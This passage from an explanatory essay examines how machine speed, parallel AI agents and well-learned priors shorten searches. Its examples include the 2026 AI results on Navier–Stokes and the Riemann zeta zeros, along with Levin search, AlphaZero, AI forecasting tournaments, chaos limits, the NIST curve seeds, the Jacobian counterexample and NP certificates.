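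If each step has ten options, a machine that tested a billion sequences a second would exhaust all sequences of 13 steps in under three hours, but would need 32 years for 18 steps. Ten thousand copies could reach 22 steps in those 32 years. A single machine running since the Earth formed would by now have completed 26 steps. Many proofs run to hundreds of steps, so no foreseeable speed would let a machine find them by trying every sequence.

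Removing options helps far more. If the searcher could safely discard eight of the ten options at every step, it could search 43 steps deep in the same three hours it took to search 13. This is why good guesses about where to look matter so much.

Speed still helps a great deal when the size of the problem is fixed. The computer described earlier would need about three weeks to find the shortest tour of 40 cities using Held and Karp's method. A machine a thousand times as fast, with enough memory, would need half an hour. In three weeks, though, the faster machine could handle only 49 cities.

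In chess, searching a few steps further ahead can also help a lot. A player typically has about 35 legal moves. Programs can skip lines of play that can't affect their choice, which at best reduces the effective number of options per turn to about six, roughly the square root of 35. In 1982 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs reported matches between versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Each extra half-move (one player's turn) added very roughly 200 rating points, and less at greater depths. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76 per cent against the weaker one.

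If each extra half-move takes six times the computation, a gain of 200 points per half-move is nearly 80 points for each doubling. A thousandfold speed-up, or ten doublings, lets the program look just under four half-moves further, but it would add almost 800 points if the gain held steady, about the gap between a good club player and the world champion. In practice the gain shrinks as programs improve, partly because the best ones draw most of their games against each other.

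A chess player benefits from seeing even slightly further than the opponent, but a proof search that stops three steps before the end has proved nothing, unless it found a useful partial result on the way. The chess figures are therefore a poor guide to how much speed would help in mathematics, where a thousandfold speed-up might be enough to solve one problem but make no difference to another.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

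Two results from 2026 give some idea of what speed and copies contribute when the machine is also skilled. The larger one concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that they do, when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

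Around 10,000 agents, all copies of an unreleased model, found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. They could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message each other. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

Multiplying the two numbers gives 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work. That is probably too high, since OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a typist at 120 words a minute about 1,500 years. Over 880,000 agent-hours, each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second, somewhat below the output speed of ordinary commercial models. If these figures are even roughly right, the agents finished in four days mainly because there were so many of them, since each wrote only about 15 times as fast as the typist.

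One agent would not necessarily have needed a century. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, so some agents tried to prove the opposite of what turned out to be true. Many others must have repeated each other's work or followed ideas that failed. Nearly 100 agents needed about 50 hours for a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). That is about 5,000 agent-hours, less than one per cent of the larger figure.

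It is also unclear from this run how much of the result was due to speed and how much to skill. OpenAI says the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. They also steered the search by giving the agents the Euler solution once they had it, and later by sharing the most useful insights from each group with the others. Separating these causes would require running the same model with a tenth of the agents, or a weaker model with all 10,000, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

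Much of the route was also already known. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Their method builds an endless series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combines them into a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the resulting outside force was not smooth. The prize problem required a smooth force, so the remaining task was to find a similar construction with one.

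A commenter on the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that knowing which path to explore had greatly reduced the search, and that the P versus NP problem in computer science offers no such path. This seems right about Navier–Stokes. It is less certain for other problems, because enough agents trying many paths might find one that people had overlooked. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, so few organisations can afford to try for now.

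### Sixty agents and 650 failures

The other result needed far less computation. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved at the time. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at certain points, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the prime numbers lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

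Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of Claude that worked on parts of the problem. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's arguments. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". Before writing up the result, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples, search 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it, and prove it again from scratch.

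Sixty agents working for 36 hours would be 2,160 agent-hours, or three months of nonstop work for one agent. But the two sessions produced only 31 million tokens, which a single copy writing 60 tokens a second could have produced in six days. The agents evidently spent most of their time on something other than writing, such as waiting for calculations to finish or for each other. The whole effort took about one four-thousandth as much text as the Navier–Stokes proof.

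Speed probably helped most by reducing the time lost to failed ideas. A mathematician who gave each idea a week would need twelve and a half years to discard 650 of them. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* notes that most serious mathematicians would not risk their time on the Riemann hypothesis at all. A machine that can fail 650 times without losing much time can attempt problems that a sensible person would avoid.

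Yet the 650 failures also show that many attempts are not enough. The successful idea was to combine two recent lines of work, one by Aryan and one by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. All of this work was available to any specialist. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. Perhaps Claude found the idea because the second session went deeper, or because reading many papers at once made the connection easier to see, or perhaps Claude was lucky. One failed session and one success are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

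### What speed does not shorten

Mathematics suits a fast machine unusually well because nearly all the work is thought or computation. Some other work is similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research teams, which might normally start experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, could complete several rounds in a working day. But engineers who use the faster service to deal with system failures are still responsible for judging and deploying the fixes, and they read no faster than before. It would take about 135 people, each reading 250 words a minute, to keep up with one copy of the model at full speed.

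Many processes outside the computer are, in Amdahl's terms, work that neither faster thought nor more copies can shorten. Builders commonly test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years has to follow them for five years, and if its result determines what the next trial should test, the next trial has to wait.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known account of these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asked what would hold them back. Cells and animals take time to grow, and much research equipment takes time to run. There is too little data to settle some questions. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vast amount of computation lets us predict them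 only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits also slow progress, and physics limits what is possible.

Amodei still expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold acceleration is possible only if the waiting that AI can't shorten makes up less than a tenth of the original time. Amodei argued that the amount of waiting isn't fixed, because a cleverer researcher can design quicker experiments or do without some of them. His example was CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Part of that delay was presumably due to missing tools and data, but part of it was because nobody had thought of the idea.

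In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mostly about the dangers of AI, Amodei kept his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed. He also kept his warning that the physical world, or the software a model has to work with, might respond too slowly for the model to use that speed. The two mathematical results don't test his forecast for biology, because neither required waiting for a biological process.

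The forecast depends largely on how many experiments a good enough researcher could avoid. A laboratory that has to test a thousand compounds one after another, at a week each, needs about 19 years. If it could predict well enough to put the right compound among the first ten, it would need at most ten weeks, even though each test would still take a week.

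## Anticipation: using probabilities to decide where to look

How much time a good prediction saves depends on the prior probability, P, that a reasoner gives to the right candidate. The priors can add up to no more than one, so at most 1/P candidates can have a prior of P or higher. A reasoner who tests the candidates from most to least likely will therefore reach the right one within 1/P tests, however many candidates there are. For example, a laboratory that gives the right compound a prior of one in ten needs at most ten tests, even if its catalogue lists a billion compounds.

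Small improvements in guessing compound over a long solution. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps with ten options at each, which makes 10^40 possible sequences. A reasoner who gives the right option a 50 per cent chance at every step gives the whole proof a probability of 0.5^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At 60 per cent, the probability rises to about one in 750 million, which shortens the search as much as using a machine nearly 1,500 times as fast. At 90 per cent it is one in 68, and a person could find the proof by hand.

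### Levin search

Candidates can also differ in how long they take to test. A likely candidate may be slow, and if the candidates are computer programs, some will run forever. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a method that deals with both problems by giving each program a share of the available time equal to its prior probability.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out the procedure. The searcher starts with a small budget of steps, gives each program a share equal to the budget times the program's prior, and checks any output. If nothing solves the problem, the searcher doubles the budget and repeats. A program that has prior P and needs t steps, including the check, succeeds once the budget reaches t/P. Since the budget doubles each time, the last one is less than twice t/P, and all the rounds together take less than four times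 t/P. For a program with a prior of one in a million that needs a thousand steps, t/P is a billion steps. The searcher doesn't have to know in advance which program will work or how long it will take.

When nothing is known about the problem, a program of L bits is usually given a prior of 2^−L, so that shorter programs get more time. That makes the method very slow for anything complicated. A program of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, has a prior of roughly one in 10^30. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, points out that every wasted bit in a program's description doubles the time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that the method also needs a quick way to check answers, because an arbitrary program can output anything. Proof assistants like Lean provide such a check for mathematics,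 but many practical problems have none.

A searcher can also learn its priors from experience. *The New AI* describes a version of Levin search that raises the prior of any program that has solved a problem and lowers the others, so the next search starts from better guesses. These adjustments are not guaranteed to be the best possible. Levin thinks people must have efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in, since they manage to prove hard theorems.

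### How AlphaZero learns which moves to examine

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to guess well in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) estimates that chess has about 10^47 possible positions and shogi about 10^71. Programmers had written useful rules of thumb for both games, but nobody had found any that worked well for Go, so a strong Go program had to learn its own.

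*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a prior probability for each legal move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations. For every move in the tree, it records the network's prior P, the number of times n it has examined the move and the average value Q of the positions that followed. To decide what to examine next, it picks the move with the highest score:

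score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the total number of times the search has examined moves from this position, and c sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

For example, let c be 1 and N be 100. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, which gives it a score of 0.17. Move B has a prior of 0.1 and an average value of 0.05, but it has had three visits, so its score is 0.30. The search therefore tries B again. If the new position is bad for the player, with a value of −0.75, B's average drops to −0.15 and its score to 0.05, so the search goes back to A.

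The search applies this rule move after move until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the value back along the path, updating n and Q for every move on it. The value changes sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. During training, AlphaZero did this 800 times before each move and chose moves roughly in proportion to how often the search had visited them.

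The games then improve the network. Training adjusts it so that its value for each position comes closer to the game's final result, and its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts. If z is the result, v the predicted value, p the network's probability for a move and π that move's share of the visits, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The search has looked at the consequences of the moves, so its visit counts are usually better than the network's first impression. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took 800 evaluations to find. The next search then starts from that better guess and can go deeper along promising lines.

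In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program. It won 28 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. Some chess programmers objected that the match had used an old version of Stockfish with poor settings. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match played under fairer conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

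AlphaZero examined fewer positions, but this did not mean less computation, because each one had to pass through a large network running on specialised chips. Its anticipation also depended partly on its earlier speed, since the network learned to guess well from the 44 million games AlphaZero played against itself during nine hours of chess training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

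Searching many positions is also still useful. Stockfish now has a small neural network that is fast enough for it to keep searching widely. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3652, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

A network can also play chess very well without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 270 million adjustable numbers that rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without working through any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess, which is grandmaster level even though ratings on that website run higher than official ones. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of Leela's networks, BT4, whose move probabilities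 alone are good enough for grandmaster play.

These networks don't show that search is unnecessary, because other programs did the searching beforehand. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to imitate a search-based engine, and Leela's networks learn from games played with search. But a trained network can sometimes recognise what a search would struggle to find. The same paper describes a position where only one move draws, by setting up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can never break. A search may look many moves ahead without establishing that the defence will always hold. The paper's network found the move and judged the position drawn.

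A move probability comes without reasons, although researchers have since taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

### Putting the advantages together

A search takes about t/P steps, so one calculation can combine speed, copies and anticipation. Suppose the right candidate has a prior probability of 10^−12 and each test takes a person one minute.

| Searcher | Prior of the right candidate | Time needed |
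|---|---|---|
| One person | 10^−12 | 1.9 million years |
| One reasoner, 100 times as fast | 10^−12 | 19,000 years |
| 10,000 such reasoners | 10^−12 | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 such reasoners | 10^−9 | 17 hours |
| One person | 10^−9 | 1,900 years |
| One person | 10^−6 | 1.9 years |

The figures for speed and copies are realistic. Fast commercial models already write a few hundred times as fast as a typist, and OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations. The better prior is realistic too. Someone who gives the right option a 50 per cent chance at each step of a 40-step solution gives the whole solution a prior of about 10^−12. Raising the chance at each step to just under 60 per cent would raise the prior to 10^−9.

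The last row is the most encouraging for people, because a person with a good enough idea of where to look finishes as quickly as 10,000 fast machines with a poor one. This is one reason a hint, or knowing that a certain kind of solution exists, can help a mathematician so much.

The calculation assumes that everyone works without a break, that the machines divide the candidates perfectly and that a test always identifies the right answer. It also assumes that all the work is thinking, with no waiting for physical experiments.

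The most fragile assumption is that the reasoner gives the right answer the prior listed in the table. A reasoner who is confident in a wrong theory may give it a prior of 10^−15, and then even the 10,000 fast machines would need 1,900 years. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so adding more of them would not correct the error.

Memory has no row of its own, but it can shorten each test. Suppose nine tenths of the work in an average test repeats work from earlier tests, such as the first part of a proof. If the machines store and share those results, the 17 hours fall to an hour and 40 minutes. More working memory might also raise the prior, by letting a reasoner notice that two distant facts are related.

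### How well AI predicts events in the world

In chess and mathematics, a machine can practise against fixed rules and find out immediately whether it was right. Forecasting world events is harder to practise this way. AI forecasters have nevertheless caught up with very good human ones, and most of the improvement is recent.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, in a tournament from January to April 2026. Both groups answered the same 99 questions, which had definite answers that would soon be known, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

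On a yes-or-no question, the score is essentially 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals give an event an 80 per cent chance, the bots give it 40 per cent, and it happens, the bots score −69. On average, the bots scored −1.25, which means the probability they gave the actual outcome was only about 1 per cent lower, in relative terms, than the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the average had been −20.03, or about 18 per cent lower.

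The difference in spring was too small to rule out chance. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, the professionals were still clearly ahead, since nine of the ten beat every bot.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the team of bots scored −0.26 in the summer tournament and that only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Combining all 274 bots produced a much worse score, −12.08. The weaker bots lowered the combined score, even though averaging can cancel out errors that differ from one forecaster to the next.

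Other contests have had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. In May, AI matched the superforecasters on questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The benchmark's other questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events that call for more judgement. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on those too, though the difference could easily be luck.

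One weakness of that comparison is that the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. *The copier line* identifies another problem. Forecasters could see the current market price on the market questions, but 442 of the 527 on the leaderboard did worse than that price, and none demonstrably did better. Copying the price would have beaten most of the field, so matching superforecasters on these questions doesn't prove that an AI knows anything the market has missed.

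A few AI systems have made money by betting against the market. According to the Hindustan Times article, a developer at the company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. With many people betting, a result like that may owe a lot to luck. Another company, FutureSearch, had gained 6 per cent on $100,000 since June, which is probably more typical.

The machines' success seems to come largely from doing more work per question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Human forecasters often have no time to look up how often similar things happened before, so they have to rely on judgement. AI can use these base rates for nearly every part of a forecast. But it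 can be overconfident, misapply probability or miss a connection that other forecasters see.

AI systems have failed more seriously on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to have fully understood the questions. Current systems are probably better, but experts who spoke to the blog's author thought they were still behind the best people.

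Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what to do. Suppose voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already weakening. A crash would then be more likely after a Democratic victory, even if the victory did nothing to cause it. Someone choosing between plans needs to know what each plan would cause. A good score on ordinary forecasting questions is only indirect evidence that a forecaster can predict this.

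### The limit set by chaos

Some events are hard to predict however well a forecaster reasons. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the measurement of its present state grows exponentially. If the error doubles in a time D, starts at size e and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size E, the forecast lasts for

T = D × log₂(E / e)

A measurement a thousand times as precise makes e a thousand times smaller, which adds log₂ 1000, or about ten, doubling times to the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, that would be about 20 more days. Adding 40 days would take a measurement a million times as precise.

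A simple chaotic system shows why. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part and repeats. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and discards the first. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits of the starting number can therefore follow it for about 20 steps before the known digits run out. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely adds about ten digits, and so about ten steps. A faster computer or a cleverer method doesn't help, because the missing digits are not in the data.

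The formula may even overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Errors in small features such as individual storm clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in precision may extend the forecast by less than the one before. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, lists three limits on long forecasts: imperfect data, an imperfect model and too little computing time. A better reasoner could reduce the last two, but it would need better instruments to improve the data.

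It is less clear how far this applies to human affairs. Sotala cites evidence that people can predict geopolitical events up to about a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, but do little better than chance at three to five years. Chaos may explain part of that decline. People may also lack data or use poor models, and a machine could reduce those problems.

### Sotala's argument that machines could still improve on experts

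Sotala (2017) argues that prediction can have limits without people being anywhere near them. He is replying to writers who concluded from those limits that intelligence far above the human level would bring little benefit. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and it would be an odd coincidence if those constraints had capped human intelligence right at the point where more would stop being useful.

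His positive argument starts from research showing that human experts rarely compare all their options. They recognise a situation and know what usually follows or, if it is unfamiliar, mentally simulate what might happen. For example, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and hardly affected by water. The floor collapsed just after they left. The real fire was in a basement he hadn't known existed. He had noticed that his expectations were wrong but couldn't explain why.

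Sotala argues that machines could improve on experts in both recognition and simulation. People's mental simulations seem to involve only about three causes and six changes of state, possibly because working memory is limited. Computer models already handle thousands of variables. A machine could also investigate several possible causes at once and combine what it found, whereas a person who follows up one detail may lose track of the rest.

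Sotala argues that even a slightly better simulation can be much more useful. When Poland moved from socialism to a market economy, one professor predicted the consequences fairly well by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts named only inflation and unemployment, and their predictions mostly followed their political views. The professor did not foresee that the government would close unproductive factories more cautiously than it had promised. Adding that one factor might have improved his forecast considerably.

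Superforecasters are Sotala's main evidence that people differ greatly in foresight. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. Their fine distinctions between probabilities also helped, since rounding to the nearest 5 per cent made their forecasts worse. But Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, which supports his claim that prediction can improve greatly without exponentially more computation. The example gives less support to the idea that much larger simulations would produce much better forecasts, because the superforecasters' advantage seems to have come from choosing and weighing a few factors well.

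For pattern recognition, Sotala relies on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who worked out when intuition can be trusted. An expert needs stable connections between what they can observe and what happens next, as well as quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, but stockbrokers and parole officers have much less to learn from, and experience often does little to improve their judgement.

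Whether a connection is observable depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. A computer using only people's Facebook "likes" has described their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. A machine may therefore find patterns, where they exist, in subjects that seem unpredictable to people.

A machine can also get feedback without waiting for new events. Chess players learn by covering up a grandmaster's next move, predicting it and then checking, and a machine could do the same with huge numbers of old games, emails and scientific papers. This works less well for conditional forecasts when the records don't show what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

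One of Sotala's predictions has held up well. He wrote that theorem provers could often identify valid steps but not the ones worth taking, and that adding learned intuition might eventually make them superhuman at mathematics. Results in forecasting support his view less clearly, because AI systems have so far only matched the best people. They may go on to do much better, or both may be approaching the limit of what anyone can predict from the available information.

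Sotala does not expect any machine to make a single plan that allows for everything. He compares such a machine to an expert game player, who can't work out a win from the first move but keeps responding better than a novice does. Correcting the plan often also avoids much of the difficulty with chaos. If errors double every two days, the initial error in a 20-day forecast grows by a factor of about a thousand, but a planner who measures again every morning faces only one day's growth, a factor of 1.4. This does not help with actions whose effects are irreversible, because the planner must still be able to change course.

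## Why some solutions are easy to check but have no short explanation

A solution that took decades to find can be easy to understand. In October 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude answered a question about internet security that people had been asking for years, and the answer fits in one sentence.

In 2000, the US standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in encryption. Much of the web relies on them. To define each curve, the designers took an arbitrary 20-byte number called a seed, scrambled it with a standard procedure and derived part of the curve from the result. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen seeds that produced curves it could break. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story was that Jerry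 Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had scrambled a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and forgotten the details.

Claude set the joke aside and supposed that the NSA had used a common random number generator of the 1990s. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how Claude compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. Several seeds had zeros at the top of every 32-bit block, a pattern with a 1 in 5,810 probability of occurring by chance, and this pointed to one generator. For other seeds, Claude reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The investigation took less than half an hour.

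The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) describes the full procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. It starts the generator with the current time, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and discards any seed that doesn't produce a valid curve. P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and its seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer in 2023, wrote his own program to check it.

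The recipe also removes most of the suspicion. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion (2^30) choices. The attack that critics had described needed about 2^70 choices. The recipe yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing.

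### How people came to understand the Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was harder to explain. It consists of three formulas, which turn a point (x, y, z) into another point:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can confirm by substitution. For example, F₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second point and −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 at the third. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes a page of algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed both facts in the proof assistant Isabelle within about a day of the announcement.

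Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that it is easy to find maps that merge points, and easy to find maps with a constant determinant. It is hard to find a map that does both. The mathematician Terence Tao counted the obstacles in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The counterexample's three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to vanish. Each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 in total. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

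Two days after the announcement, he could explain most of it. Suppose someone multiplies a linear expression, such as t − 1, by a quadratic one, such as (t − 2)(t − 3). Three different pairs give the same product, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. But a person who already knows roughly what the pair was can tell which factor it was, provided the two expressions have no root in common, because a small change in the product moves its roots only slightly. So multiplication can be undone near any such pair but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

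Tao then had to turn these pairs into points of ordinary three-dimensional space. He restricted the products to a carefully chosen family and calculated that the matching pairs form a space equivalent to the ordinary one. He called this step a miracle and had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how somebody could have found the map without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he starts from the expression x + x²y + x³z, makes the simplest choice at every step and arrives at essentially the same map using elementary algebra. However, he had already seen the map and took his starting expression from its third formula. The right simple choice at each step is much easier to recognise when you know that the steps lead to a counterexample.

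People can now reconstruct the counterexample and use its ideas on new cases, so it meets both conditions for being intelligible. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) extended a geometric explanation by David Speyer to build new counterexamples in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

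### What NP says about checking

Computer scientists use the class NP to define problems whose answers are easy to check. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. When n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n, which grows exponentially, is about 10^30.

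For the seeds, the certificate is a clock time and a position in the sequence, and checking it takes one run of the generator. Trying every n-bit starting value would take up to 2^n runs, but Claude avoided most of that work because this generator is weak enough to run backwards. Some problems in NP can be solved quickly, but nobody has answered the P versus NP question, which asks whether all of them can.

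Strictly, the term NP applies to families of problems that can grow without limit, not to a single question like Keller's. But a version that asks for a counterexample up to a given degree, with numbers up to a given length, does belong to NP. The certificate would be the map and the points it sends to the same place.

A proof is a certificate. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols. If the time grew only slightly faster than k, he thought, a machine could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved Gödel's claim that the time must grow at least in proportion to k. This limit is very weak, since just reading a proof takes about that long.

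A certificate shows that an answer is right, but it may not explain why. The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. Showing that something doesn't exist may require ruling out every possibility, and most complexity theorists expect that some problems in NP have no short certificates for "no" answers.

### Two hundred terabytes about right-angled triangles

A problem about whole numbers shows the difference between the two answers. Three whole numbers that can be the sides of a right-angled triangle, such as 3, 4 and 5, are called a Pythagorean triple. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can all be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

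In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first result is easy to check. They published a colouring, and a person who took ten seconds to check each of the roughly 9,500 triples would finish in about 26 hours.

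Proving that the answer was no meant ruling out 2^7825 colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The researchers' program divided the problem into about a million parts and used logical deductions to eliminate enormous groups of colourings at once. It ran on 800 processors for two days and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes, which another program checked. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 250,000 years to read it. The researchers also made a 68-gigabyte version, but it consists of instructions for regenerating the proof and is no easier to understand.

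Part of the reason 7,825 fails is that it is the longest side of seven right-angled triangles with whole-number sides. In every valid colouring of the smaller numbers, at least one of these triangles has two red shorter sides and at least one has two blue ones, so 7,825 can be neither colour. But the proof shows that this happens in every valid colouring only by ruling out the alternatives, and gives no further reason for it. Nor does it help someone who wants to try three colours.

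The theorem leaves open whether a short reason exists. A long proof by cases shows only that this method needed many cases.

### The four-colour theorem and surveyability

Philosophers had already argued about such proofs for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their strategy is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map can't contain such a country.

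Appel and Haken applied the same idea to more than 1,400 arrangements of countries. They showed that every map contains at least one of these arrangements and that none of them can occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. Checking the arrangements took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

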